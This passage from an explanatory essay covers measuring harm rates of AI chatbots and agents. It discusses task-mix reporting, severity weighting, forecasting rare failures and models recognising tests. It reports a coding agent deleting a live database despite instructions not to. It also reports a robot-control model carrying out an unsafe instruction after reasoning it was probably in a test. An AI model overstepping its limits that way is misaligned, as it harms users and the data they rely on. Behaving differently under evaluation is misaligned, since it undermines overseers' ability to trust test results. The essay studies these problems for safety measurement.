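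By one estimate, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while exposure rose from 4 million to 12 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though total harm grew. After allowing for uncertainty, the estimated chance that harm per conversation fell while exposure rose is 59%.

However, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations rather than counting them. They assumed that a constant 0.15% of weekly users had conversations about a crisis, then applied OpenAI's figures for how often its models answered difficult ones badly. The estimated improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's evaluations, not from what happened to users. If people came to trust chatbots with more serious crises, the estimate wouldn't reflect it.

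Driverless cars have much better data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it has records of the miles they drive (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study that compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on each of eleven types of crash, over 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

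*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says that a fair comparison of crash rates must account for geography, road type and operating conditions as well as miles driven. A self-driving car that only drove on quiet streets in good weather could have fewer crashes per mile than the average human driver without driving any better.

An AI company could publish the equivalent for agents. In the opening example, its report would be:

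| | Tasks | Harmful errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, at first | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| High-stakes, later | 40,000 | 800 | 2% |
| Other, at first | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
| Other, later | 60,000 | 60 | 0.1% |

A reader could see that the agent hadn't changed. The company should define the classes before it sees the results. It should also report what the agents were permitted to do and how closely people supervised them, since light supervision may miss some of the harm. It should count tasks rather than actions, because if a successor took twice as many actions to do the same job, its errors per action would halve even if it caused just as much harm.

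Severe harm needs to be reported separately. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, with low-severity violations scored at 0.25 and high-severity ones at 1. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one with low-severity violations in 4%. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophes.

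Current laws won't provide such tables. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and providers and deployers of high-risk systems, to report serious incidents, but doesn't require anyone to pool or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and don't require public disclosure.

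### What tests before release can add

A test can include high-stakes tasks before anyone delegates them. For example, a team can give an agent a copy of its customer database and see whether it deletes anything. But the overall harm rate in testing depends on the mix of tasks the tester chooses. If half the tests were high-stakes, the original agent would cause harm in 1.05% of all tests, more than three times its initial rate in use. Weighting the results for each class of task by its expected share of use would give a better forecast, as long as the test tasks resemble real ones.

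Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI did, starts from a realistic mix of requests. Williams and colleagues also replayed public conversations from WildChat, so that outsiders could make similar forecasts. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44 with this public data and 1.75 with recent private data. They caution that such forecasts apply only to the kind of traffic replayed, and may fail when a model gains new capabilities, such as access to new tools.

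Tests can also miss very rare failures. If a catastrophe occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting for the skewed sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes giving each test query a continuous risk score, then forecasting failures at a much larger scale from how risk grows with the number of queries. This forecasting method helps with the small size of tests, but it doesn't account for changes in what people ask.

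Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it behaves differently in them.

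In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. If models act more safely when they suspect a test, tests could make them look safer than they are. The gap could also arise because the most obvious dangers are both the most likely to raise suspicion and the easiest to refuse. *SayDo* finds no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusal might be correct, then carried out the instruction anyway.

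Making tests more realistic may not stop models from recognizing them when the work is high-stakes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that models probably aren't yet used for many of the tasks that concern safety researchers. A model with this information could reasonably infer from the task alone that it may be in a test. Test results may therefore be least trustworthy for the tasks that have no deployment data.

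### Tasks nobody has delegated

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to make changes, according to Kumar and colleagues. A company that never lets agents touch its live database will have no such incidents, but its harm rate for that work is undefined because agents never did any of it. Reweighting can't fix this, since it needs a rate to start from. Abraham and colleagues similarly treat a lack of recorded incidents as "absence of evidence", not evidence of absence.

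Suppose users start giving the original agent a new kind of task, which makes up a share s of its work and causes harm at an unknown rate u. If the rest of the work keeps its first mix, the overall rate becomes:

new overall rate = (1 − s) · 0.29% + s · u

If s is 5%, the new rate is 0.38% when u is 2%, but 1.28% when u is 20%. We can't tell from the agent's past record which value of u is right. Users may have withheld the new tasks because they expected the agent to fail, in which case u may well be high. Or they may have expected it to do well but thought a mistake would be too serious to risk, in which case u could be low.

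A company can estimate how often an agent makes harmful errors on tasks it doesn't yet trust the agent with by delegating some of them under strong safeguards, such as working on a copy of the database. If the agent makes no harmful errors in 300 randomly chosen tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a harmful error. The sample must also represent the tasks users will later delegate. If engineers choose only the safest database changes for the trial, they will learn only about work they already trusted the agent to do.
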